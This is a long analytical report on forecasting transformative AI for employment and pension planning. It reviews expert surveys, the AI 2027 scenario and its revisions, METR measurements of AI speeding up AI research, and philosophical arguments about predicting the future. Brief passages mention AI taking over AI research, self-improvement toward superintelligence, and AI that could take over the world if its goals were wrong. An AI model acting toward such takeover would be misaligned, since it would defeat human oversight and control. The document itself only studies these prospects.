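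The experts also gave 2030 as the median year for eight-hour tasks. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings. At the pace the experts expected for 2026, models would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027. If they didn't reach it until the middle of 2030, each doubling would have to take almost three years. The two medians could come from different people, and some experts may have expected progress to slow sharply. But anyone who uses both figures in one plan should first ask why progress would slow so soon.

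In the same survey, which predates the mathematical results of autumn 2026, the panel's median arrival date for AGI was 2050. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047. The experts had already raised their expectations since 2025. Among people who answered both times, the average rating of how much AI will matter by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity.

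LEAP's most disputed question gave respondents three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, but scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people. In the rapid one, AI compresses years of research into weeks. Critics objected that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress and that there was no option for less. One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to pick the closest match, and that some thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

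A more serious problem was how the institute reported the answers. It had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but published the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a probability. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of panelists to call it rapid, would answer 23% while giving rapid progress no chance of being the best match. Planners therefore can't use the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after the blogger titotal and others raised this point.

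### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. It drew on a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extrapolated the growth in METR's task time horizon to the point where AI could do very long projects.

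In June titotal published a long critique of the model, arguing that many different curves fit the same few data points and that the model gave too much weight to curves in which progress speeds up by itself. The model also failed to reproduce the past when titotal ran it backward. Titotal concluded that people should not base major decisions on the model.

The group accepted that the code contained errors, which explained much of the poor fit to the past, and paid titotal and another critic $500 each. It defended the accelerating curves on the grounds that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth can never reach. It also argued that a flawed model is better than intuition alone, because anyone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AGI will arrive.

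The next table shows how the group's median dates changed. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are members of the group. Their later forecasts are for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original time-horizon model, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | August 2027 |
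| Same model, corrected | Superhuman coder | – | November 2029 |
| New model, around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Update, spring 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the last change. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, because new models had improved quickly and METR had revised its measurements. He also decided that an automated coder would need to handle only one-year projects, rather than three-year ones.

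With steady doubling from 1.5 hours, and 2,000 working hours in a year, a three-year project is 12 doublings away and a one-year project is 10.4 away. Suppose the target changes from a three-year project to a one-year project, and the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. These two modest changes of opinion cut the wait by two years, from 66 months (12 × 5.5) to about 42 (10.4 × 4). The group's own dates are earlier because it expects growth to speed up.

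### Failure or learning?

Revising a forecast doesn't by itself show failure, because a forecaster who never changes a date is ignoring new evidence. If a forecaster gives a yes-or-no event probability p and then responds correctly to evidence, the squared changes in that probability will add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time the answer is known. The corrections to the original model lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. That change contributes 0.25², or about 0.06, to an expected total of about 0.25, so its size alone would not be suspicious.

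The cause of this revision matters more than its size. No new events justified the drop, and anyone who checked the code in April 2025 could have found the errors. The revision reflected a failure, though a public one that critics could help fix. The changes in spring 2026 mostly reflected learning, because they followed new models and measurements. Kokotajlo's shorter requirement for the automated coder falls somewhere between the two, because it was a judgment prompted by one impressive model.

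A forecaster who always revises in the same direction is probably biased. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* points out that people who can guess which way they will revise next should already have revised. It tracked prominent forecasters and found that most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, later during 2025, and earlier again at the start of 2026, so the group as a whole did not show this pattern. But its members moved together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

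The revisions also limit how such dates can be used. Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half in three months, and Lifland's by slightly more. If a decision depends on whether the automated coder arrives in 2028 or 2030, the advice will probably change before the ministry signs the building contract.

Later forecasts may not be directly comparable with earlier ones because the group changed its assumptions. In its next update, the group said its dates would now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible, so a government pause would delay the real event without making the forecast wrong. By then the group judged that AI was advancing at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from about 65% in the spring.

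### Has progress left the old trends?

Most of these forecasts extend a trend, so their usefulness depends on how long trends last. Evidence from late 2026 conflicts. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and a similar index from METR have stayed on trend, but OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text have not.

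Pretraining loss falls as a model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's loss data and proposed pretraining loss as a common measure for AI developers. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. One year at the new rate would bring loss to a level that the old trend would have reached about six years later.

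This result warrants caution, partly because it rests on 13 models from one company, tested on that company's own code. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the jump came when it fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, a steep fall in 2026 is weak evidence about 2027, because OpenAI can apply that accumulated research only once.

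Loss also leaves out part of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Techkoll reports that METR researchers have suggested another explanation for the mismatch, which they present as a hypothesis. Models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, so better text prediction may not bring an equal gain on benchmarks.

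The other evidence of faster progress comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

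The answer depends heavily on the method of analysis. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

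This matters for forecasting because a speed-up caused by AI could feed on itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must already be helping researchers:

- Progress comes from better software and from more computation. If software normally provides between half and two-thirds of it, and growth in computation stays the same, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times.
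- Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor has to become 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as productive.
- Ideas also get harder to find, which raises the figure to perhaps 10.

Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold gain. Cotra writes that if AI's help keeps growing as the models improve, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and puts the speed-up several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument because, in the same calculation, making researchers ten times as productive only doubled the pace of progress. Further gains in labor may also bring much smaller gains in progress.

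The next table shows how soon AI would make the progress that the old trend placed five years away.

| Pace compared with the old trend | Time to make five years' progress |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times (METR's lowest estimate) | 4.5 years |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 3.6 years |
| 1.9 times (central estimate for Anthropic) | 2.6 years |
| 2.9 times (METR's highest estimate) | 1.7 years |
| 1.9 times now, with the pace doubling every year | 1.5 years |

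The last row is an illustration, not a forecast. The other rows alone show that a five-year forecast made from pre-2025 data could be out of date in two to four years. Trends can still be useful, because a planner can refit them to new data.

AI progress has also departed from earlier trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results and compared how well each predicted results not used to fit it. By April 2026, three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, mainly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Even so, extrapolation worked well for most benchmarks in the 2025 survey. The evidence supports extrapolating trends in AI capability about a year ahead and treating three-year extrapolations as more likely to underestimate progress than to overestimate it.

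These forecasts may become harder to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A benchmark can no longer show progress once models answer nearly every question correctly, so a ministry that ties its plans to one test score should choose a replacement in advance.

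### From capability to employment

The ministry is mainly interested in jobs, which a forecast of AI ability does not directly predict. AI companies' revenue is closer to an economic effect than a test score is, and the 2025 survey underestimated it. But $30.4 billion is only about 0.1% of the US economy, so forecasts of that revenue can be wrong by a factor of two without the error showing up in national statistics.

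Some effects will also arrive long after the capability that causes them. In LEAP's 2025 survey, the median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 5% of sales of recently approved US drugs by 2030, and 25% by 2040. Several panelists pointed out that a drug typically takes more than ten years to get through trials and approval. Faster AI research in 2026 could therefore have little effect on drug sales in 2030 but a large one in 2040.

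A March 2026 survey of economists by Karger and colleagues separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If the economists learned that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030, their median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 would fall by 3.3 percentage points, but their 80% band would still be 20 points wide. In a country with 10 million adults, the drop would be 330,000 workers and the band would span 2 million.

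Most of the uncertainty about employment in 2050 would therefore remain even if the ministry had a perfect forecast of what AI could do in 2030. Employment also depends on how quickly employers adopt AI, which new jobs appear, and whether people who could live on other income choose to work. Economists may be wrong about all of these, and in their forecasts they assume much less disruption than some AI researchers expect. Nobody can score their first forecasts until 2030, when the college is due to open.

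## Arguments about forecasting past a transformation

Some of the ministry's commitments could outlast a transformation. If transformative AI arrives in 2050, the pension promise to today's 25-year-olds will still have 41 years to run. Some writers think nobody can say anything useful about the years after a transformation, so a forecast should end when it arrives. Others think parts of the distant future are easier to predict than the next few decades.

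Imagining an English farmer in 1700 trying to describe 1900 is a good way to test both views, because the industrial revolution happened between those dates.

### Vinge's opaque wall

The best-known argument for stopping comes from a mathematician who also wrote science fiction. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Technology will soon create minds greater than human ones, probably between 2005 and 2030.
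2. Those minds will make progress much faster, partly by creating still greater minds.
3. The new world will differ from the human past as much as people differ from other animals.
4. At that point, people will have to discard their models of the world.

Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years away, but their extrapolations now put it in the near future.

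The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three, because a weaker mind can predict a result without predicting how a stronger one will reach it. A beginner playing chess against a champion can expect to lose without knowing which moves the champion will make. Vinge doesn't fully keep to the fourth step either. He predicts that the new minds will communicate far faster than speech allows, that they will copy and merge parts of themselves, and that machines of human ability will still fill many minor roles.

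The chess reply works only if the forecaster knows what the stronger player wants. The rules of chess define that goal, but nothing comparable defines the goals of a machine that nobody has built yet. Forecasters can therefore know much less about what future minds will want than about the laws of physics those minds will have to obey.

Vinge also separates minds that only think faster than people from minds of a different kind. A dog's mind, for example, might never reach a human insight even if it ran at high speed for a thousand years. The argument that forecasting hits a wall is much stronger for minds of a different kind. If AI only adds many fast researchers who think roughly as people do, a forecaster can still describe the result as ordinary research done in less time.

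The farmer had an easier task, since people in 1900 were no cleverer by nature than people in 1700. He could have correctly predicted that they would eat bread, marry, pay taxes and worry about the harvest. But he would probably have been wrong about their work, since by 1900 only about one British worker in ten was in farming. His correct predictions would therefore be of little use to an employment ministry.

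### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper offered a logical argument that would apply even without superhuman minds. The blog post *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* quotes it in full from the preface to Popper's 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its core has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
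2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded that there could be no science of history comparable to theoretical physics. He was arguing against "historicism", the search for laws or patterns that reveal where history is heading, which he blamed for much of the harm done by communism and fascism. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he thought this argument refuted historicism, while his arguments from the 1930s had shown only that it was "a poor method".

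Popper considered the second step decisive and convincing in itself: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could write down tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it.

That is true of a discovery's content, but people can forecast that someone will make a discovery without knowing what it will be. In 2025, AI experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, without needing to know the proof. Their forecast may have been too low, but it was logically possible to make one.

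Popper also limited the conclusion himself, ruling out only predictions of developments that depend on new knowledge. He accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under given conditions. The farmer could not have described a locomotive without going a long way toward inventing one, but he could have said that if anyone found a cheap way to move grain long distances, faraway farmers would compete with him. By the late 19th century, railways and steamships were bringing American wheat to Britain, and many British farmers were in financial trouble.

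In reply to Popper's argument, Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that if climatologists can forecast conditions in 2100, then forecasting dangerous AI is harder but not a different kind of task. According to the blog post, however, climatologists use physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while AI forecasters use trends, which stop. A child's growth rate in the first two years, for example, doesn't continue until age fifty.

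The distinction between laws and trends is useful, but it doesn't cleanly separate climate forecasting from AI forecasting. Climatologists can use physics to calculate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. But how much people will emit by 2100 depends on which energy technologies they invent, and Popper thought nobody could predict inventions. Climatologists therefore publish separate projections for strong and weak climate policy, and AI forecasters can do the same.

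Popper also argued, in a passage that the decision-making blog Farnam Street quotes, that history is a single process that happens only once, and that someone who had watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, could not foresee the butterfly. Forecasters of transformative change have perhaps two earlier cases to study, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and the two differed a great deal. This is a good reason to distrust any supposed law of history, but not laws that people have tested on other things, such as the law that nothing travels faster than light.

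### Small causes with large effects

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that even a simple model of the atmosphere can behave unpredictably. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, lists this among the reasons to doubt that anyone can foresee the far future. The argument runs:

1. In some systems, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones.
2. Human societies may be systems of this kind.
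3. Nobody can measure the present exactly.
4. Beyond some distance, forecasts will therefore fail even if the theory behind them is perfect.

Better measurement extends a forecast surprisingly little. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather 1,000 times more precisely makes up for only about ten doublings, so it extends the forecast by about 20 days.

The farmer could not have used any theory of politics to predict who would be on the throne in 1900, because that depended on whether one child survived a fever. In July 1700 the Duke of Gloucester, the only surviving child of the future Queen Anne, died after a short illness at the age of eleven. Parliament responded by settling the succession on a German family, the House of Hanover. Queen Victoria, who reigned in 1900, was their descendant.

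The reply is that this kind of sensitivity limits our ability to predict which outcome will happen much more than our ability to predict the range of possible outcomes. Averages and ranges often stay stable while the details vary. The farmer couldn't say whether it would rain on his land on July 1, 1900, but he knew that July would be warmer than January.

Small differences don't always average out. One can decide which of two lasting conditions a society ends up in, for example by determining whether a crisis becomes a nuclear war, and then the average of the two describes neither. It is also unclear how far the argument's second step, that errors double regularly, holds for social forecasts. If it did, the errors should soon become enormous, but Rethink Priorities found that they grew gradually and roughly in a straight line over 20 years of data.

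### Limits that still apply afterward

Forecasters who look past a transformation usually start with physical limits. Karnofsky has argued that today's economic growth can't last another 10,000 years. At 2% a year, the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size in 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Spreading to other galaxies wouldn't help, since even light needs far longer than 8,200 years to cross our own.

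The conclusion that growth will slow is about as safe as any claim about the next 10,000 years, and it requires no knowledge of future inventions. One can object that value can increase without using more matter, since a better song uses no more atoms than a worse one. But if growth continued without slowing, each atom would eventually have to support several world economies, which is hard to believe.

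This limit is too far away to help the ministry with 2070. However, a transformation would speed up growth and so bring the limit closer.

| Yearly growth | Years until the economy is 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as large |
|---|---|
| 2% | 8,200 |
| 10% | 1,700 |
| 30% | 620 |
| 100% | 230 |

Limits on particular resources can arrive earlier. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth receives roughly 173,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would equal all that sunlight in about 460 years. Long before then, the waste heat would make the planet unlivable, so either energy use will grow more slowly or much of it will move into space.

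Such reasoning can go wrong when it counts only known resources. The farmer might have calculated, from the fuels he knew, that Britain could never burn more than its woods could grow. But in 1900 British miners dug about 225 million tons of coal. If an acre of woodland yields about as much heat each year as a ton of coal, replacing that coal with firewood would have required a forest about four times the size of Great Britain. Karnofsky's limit is safer because it allows for any use of matter that anyone might discover.

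### What competition favors

Forecasters can also use competition to predict what follows a transformation. If people, firms or machines compete for limited resources, differ in how well they gain them, and pass on their traits, those that gain the most will become more common. A forecaster can then describe the winners without knowing who they will be. Tarsney argues that an advanced civilization would probably settle other stars, based on Nick Bostrom's related idea that agents with very different goals would all want resources.

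Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) applies ordinary economics to a world of "ems", the computer emulations of human brains from his earlier polls. Ems would be cheap to copy, so employers could make another worker if wages rose above the cost of running one. Hanson therefore expects em wages to fall close to that cost, and most ems to be copies of the most productive and hard-working people.

The farmer could have argued much the same about people. If wages rose, families would raise more children, and the extra workers would push wages down again. Many economists believed this well into the 19th century. It was wrong about Britain in 1900, where workers earned well above subsistence. Output had grown faster than the population, and birth rates had been falling since the 1870s as richer parents chose smaller families.

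The first problem is less serious for Hanson's version than for the farmer's, because a child takes many years to start work and an em could start within minutes. The second problem is harder to answer, since a government could limit copying just as parents limited births. Arguments from competition hold only while nobody stops the competition. Vinge thought nobody could, because if one country banned an advance in automation, someone else would simply get it first. But he was writing about the race to build superhuman minds, and competition may be easier to stop once such minds exist.

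### States that last

Some conditions tend to last once they begin. Extinction is the clearest case, and some writers add a very stable world government or values that a society protects against change. If the future leads to such a condition, the year 3000 may be easier to forecast than the year 2060, just as someone stirring sugar into coffee can't predict the swirls but knows the coffee will end up evenly sweet.

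Suppose a period of upheaval has a 5% chance of ending each year, and is equally likely to end in lasting peace under one government or lasting rivalry between several. The chance that the upheaval is still going is 60% after ten years and 0.6% after 100. A forecaster can therefore be almost certain that the world will be in one of those two conditions after 100 years, even though the details of the tenth year could be almost anything.

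The forecaster still has no idea which of the two will happen, which for most purposes is the main question. The example also works only if the list of endings is complete and both endings are permanent. In 1700 an educated person might have listed Catholic or Protestant rule as the possible futures of Britain, but the most important change by 1900 was not on that list. Claims that the far future is easier to predict are therefore reasonable when physics limits the possible outcomes, as with the end of exponential growth, but weak when someone has merely imagined the list of outcomes.

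### Tarsney's model

Longtermism is the view that what people should do today depends mainly on how their actions affect the very distant future. Tarsney built a model to test whether this view holds given our poor ability to predict such effects.

He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Health programs in poor countries would bring about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on threats such as pandemics would slightly raise the chance that civilization still exists in 1,000 years. If the research does save civilization, the benefit lasts until an outside event erases it. For example, a later catastrophe could destroy the civilization the research saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might eventually have taken its place, and the research would make no difference from then on.

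In the simplest version, the expected benefit is

p × v / r

where p is how much the action changes the chance of the lasting state, v is how much better that state is per year, and r is the yearly chance of erasure. On average, the difference lasts 1/r years.

A smaller case shows how much depends on r. Suppose a campaign raises by one percentage point the chance that a country adopts a legal reform worth $10 million a year. The campaign's expected benefit is $100,000 in the first year, then shrinks as the risk of erasure accumulates.

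| | Erasure rate of 1% a year | Erasure rate of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the difference lasts 100 years | 37% | 90% |
| Chance that it lasts 500 years | 0.7% | 61% |
| Expected total benefit | $10 million | $100 million |
| Time until 95% of the benefit has arrived | 300 years | 3,000 years |

A $20 million campaign is worthwhile at the lower rate but not at the higher one. The last row also gives a natural horizon for studying the reform, because erasure reduces the weight of distant years just as discounting does.

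If both rates are equally likely, the expected total is $55 million, the average of the two totals. Averaging the rates first would give only $18 million. The longer the reform lasts, the more likely the lower rate is to be correct. If the reform still has an effect after 500 years, the odds are about 92 to 1 in favor of the lower rate.

For the $1 million grant, Tarsney deliberately chose values that are unfavorable to longtermism:

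- He assumed that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, it could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point. A grant of $1 million buys about two trillionths of that work, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.
- For v, he used 6 billion years of healthy life per year, roughly what the world's population enjoys now.
- If people never leave the solar system, the benefit ends after 500 million years, when the Sun may make the Earth uninhabitable.

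He also tried a version in which people start settling other stars 1,000 years from now, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around each star. The number of settled stars then grows roughly with the cube of time, so cutting the erasure rate by a factor of ten can raise the benefit 10,000-fold instead of tenfold. The table shows the benefit of the research as a multiple of that of the health programs.

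| Yearly chance of erasure | People stay in the solar system | People settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The research is the better option if the erasure rate is below about 1 in 7,400 a year with settlement, or 1 in 83 million without it. With settlement and an erasure rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, 99% of the benefit arrives within about a million years. Tarsney therefore thinks longtermists should probably care about thousands or millions of years, not billions.

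Nobody has a good way to measure the erasure rate, r. Tarsney is fairly confident that it is below 1% a year, but he can't rule out a rate so small that nothing would erase the difference before the last stars burn out. The model is most useful for showing what someone has to believe to reach each conclusion. With less cautious inputs, the research can win even without space travel. If p is 10⁻¹⁰ and the solar system supports 100 times as much well-being as today, it wins whenever r is below about 0.6% a year.

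Uncertainty about r helps the longtermist case, as it did for the legal reform. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a one in a thousand chance that the erasure rate is as low as 1 in a million. The chance of both is one in a million, and a millionth of 47 million is 47, so the research is still worth at least 47 times as much as the health programs.

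Tarsney is uneasy about this result because the research has a tiny chance of making any difference, and nearly all of its expected value comes from unlikely futures where it makes an enormous one. A planner who won't base the decision on such small probabilities can accept every number in the model and still choose the health programs.

### Do the effects wash out?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that some actions have lasting effects but argues that few decisions involve such actions. His first reason, given in *The scope of longtermism*, is that large lasting effects are rare. If the effects of an action followed a bell curve with a typical size of ten lives saved, the chance of saving more than 50 would be below one in a million. To expect very large effects on the far future, one would have to assume a very different curve.

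The evidence comes from economists who study how long the effects of historical events last. They found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas of Japan and Vietnam half a century after the American bombing. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their prewar populations by the mid-1950s. Other studies found effects that lasted for centuries, including lower trust in the parts of Africa that lost the most people to the slave trade, but Thorstad notes that many of these findings are disputed.

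The bombed cities are good evidence about damage that people can repair, but weaker evidence about extinction, since a city recovers partly because people move in from elsewhere. In Tarsney's terms, bombing has a high erasure rate and extinction a very low one. This supports the longtermist argument about extinction, but not most of the reforms and charities that longtermists might also want to justify by their distant effects.

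Thorstad's next reason is that good and bad effects may cancel out. A careless driver might kill the future founder of a world government or that founder's chief opponent. Rome's destruction of Carthage surely changed the modern world, but even today nobody can say whether for better or worse. If the evidence about an action's distant effects is very weak, a careful forecaster should stay close to the assumption that these effects average out to zero.

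Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, turned this idea into a model in which forecasts become noisier with distance and a sensible person gives distant ones less weight. Whether the far future then stops mattering depends on how fast the noise grows. Under the earlier estimate for aid programs, a forecast t years ahead gets a weight of 1 / (1 + t/60). For a program that promises the same benefit every year, the first 1,000 years are then worth about 172 years of benefits at full weight, and the rest of the first million years add another 411, so most of the value still lies in the far future.

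If the noise grows with the square of distance instead, the weight is 1 / (1 + (t/60)²), and 96% of the value falls in the first 1,000 years. With 20 years of data, nobody can tell these two curves apart at a distance of centuries. Whether effects wash out depends on a part of the curve that nobody has observed.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, goes further and says that effects more than a billion years away should have no influence on decisions. One of his arguments is that anyone can invent a plausible story in which a terrible act has good distant effects. Suppose a nuclear war has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity, but scares the survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% a century. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years then rises from 13.3% to 14.0%. Schwitzgebel argues that no one has a good way to choose between this story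 and the usual one, in which research on extinction risks improves the far future.

Even slightly uneven odds, such as 50.1% to 49.9%, would revive the longtermist argument because the stakes are enormous. Schwitzgebel therefore has to claim that people should treat the odds as exactly balanced, or not calculate with them at all. Tarsney considers a similar worry, that a lasting civilization might swing between good and bad conditions, and replies that an exact balance would be an improbable coincidence. This reply is fair if the odds describe the world, but less convincing if they only describe how little anyone knows.

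Schwitzgebel also points out that an action might have infinitely many good and bad effects, in which case no one can add them up. Longtermists can avoid this by ignoring everything after the last stars burn out, on the grounds that nobody can predict it. But if ignorance justifies that cutoff, it may also justify an earlier one. He prefers to plan for the next several hundred years.

Thorstad's last reason is that people can choose only among options they have thought of. For example, a donor with $5,000 is choosing among half a dozen charities. Preventing blindness in a particular group of children on particular days might change the course of history, but the donor has no way to find those children.

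Thorstad grants that longtermists may be right about one program, the Space Guard Survey, which has found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer wide for $70 million. Astronomers can predict orbits over a century, and extinction is permanent, so his objections have little force here. He estimates that the survey costs about $7 per future life saved if the future holds 10 trillion people. That figure seems to leave out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact in a century. With that chance included, and his one-in-a-million chance that an impact causes extinction, the cost is about $42,000 per life. Health charities can save a life for about $3,000, so the survey does better only if the future holds more than about 140 trillion people. Some of the population estimates he cites are far higher.

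### Events, bounds and scenarios

Much of this disagreement disappears once a planner separates predictions of particular events from claims about bounds and tendencies. Vinge, Popper and Lorenz give good reasons not to predict particular events after a transformation. Arguments from physics, competition and lasting states support only bounds and tendencies. Tarsney makes the same distinction in the model, where people can foresee a few general trends more than 1,000 years ahead but not the fluctuations around them.

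Scenarios involve weaker claims than either. Thorstad reports that risk analysts who advise on very long-term dangers increasingly list possible dangers and prepare for them without estimating how likely each one is.

| Statement | What the farmer could have said about 1900 | Suitable horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A particular event, with a probability | "There is a 10% chance that a Stuart will be on the throne" | Until such forecasts stop beating the base rate: a few years for most technology and politics, up to about 25 for some slow changes |
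| A bound or tendency | "July will be warmer than January" | As long as the law or pressure behind it lasts, even past a transformation |
| A scenario without a probability | "If grain becomes cheap to move, rents here will fall" | As long as the decision has effects |

For the ministry, this means forecasting employment in particular occupations only a few years ahead. It can set an upper bound on the number of new pensioners in 2068, which can't exceed the number of 25-year-olds now in the country plus any people born in the same year who arrive later. This doesn't limit the cost, because medicine could let them draw pensions for much longer than anyone now expects.

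Scenarios can run to 2091 or later. One could have high output and few jobs, another could have slow growth and many more years of retirement, and officials could check whether the pension remains affordable in each. Officials should not add detail just to make the scenarios convincing. If a scenario has five independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all five are correct is only about one in three.

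## Planning when the date of transformation is unknown

The ministry's officials can use scenarios to decide what to prepare for, but they still have to decide how much to spend preparing for each scenario. That depends partly on when transformative AI could arrive, and informed people give dates ranging from 2027 to the next century.

### The case for a wide range of dates

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that planners facing this disagreement should use a wide distribution over arrival dates instead of picking a side. Many well-informed people from different fields disagree, so a planner with a narrow range has to assume that hardly any of the others see things more clearly. Most of these people also have wide ranges of their own, so trusting only one of them would usually still leave the planner with a wide range.

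Ord's main example is Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. In early 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides the distribution by US presidential term:

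| Term | Chance of arrival |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| 2029–2033 | 35% |
| 2033–2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

The table is already out of date. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all, including Kokotajlo, now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They mean an AI that a company would choose to rely on alone over employing the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance before 2029. This milestone differs from the table's, but the current term should now probably get more than 28%.

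Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. His threshold is AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that has doubled the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gave the same median in Wiblin's July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He expects a later date partly because nobody knows how many more abilities AI will need after it has mastered the current benchmarks.

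Disagreement among experts is a weaker reason for a wide range if some of them have better arguments. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* thought Ord should have narrowed his range at least as far as Lifland had. Another objected to Ord's examples of transformative effects, which include AI making half of all people permanently unemployable. These effects could come years apart, so one date can't represent them all. The employment ministry cares most about the effect on jobs.

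### What a long project is worth

Ord once thought he had too little time to write another book before AI transformed the world. A book needs about five years to have a real impact, including the time to find a publisher and reach readers. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. If the book is worthless when AI arrives that soon and unaffected otherwise, it keeps 80% of its expected value. So he now thinks he gave too much weight to the worry about running out of time.

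A ten-year project loses more of its value. Ord's figures imply a 10% chance of arrival within three years, 20% within five and 50% within about 12. Interpolating between these on a logarithmic time scale gives about 44% within ten years, so the project keeps 56%. On Kokotajlo's figures from early 2026, a ten-year project that starts in January 2027 keeps 24%.

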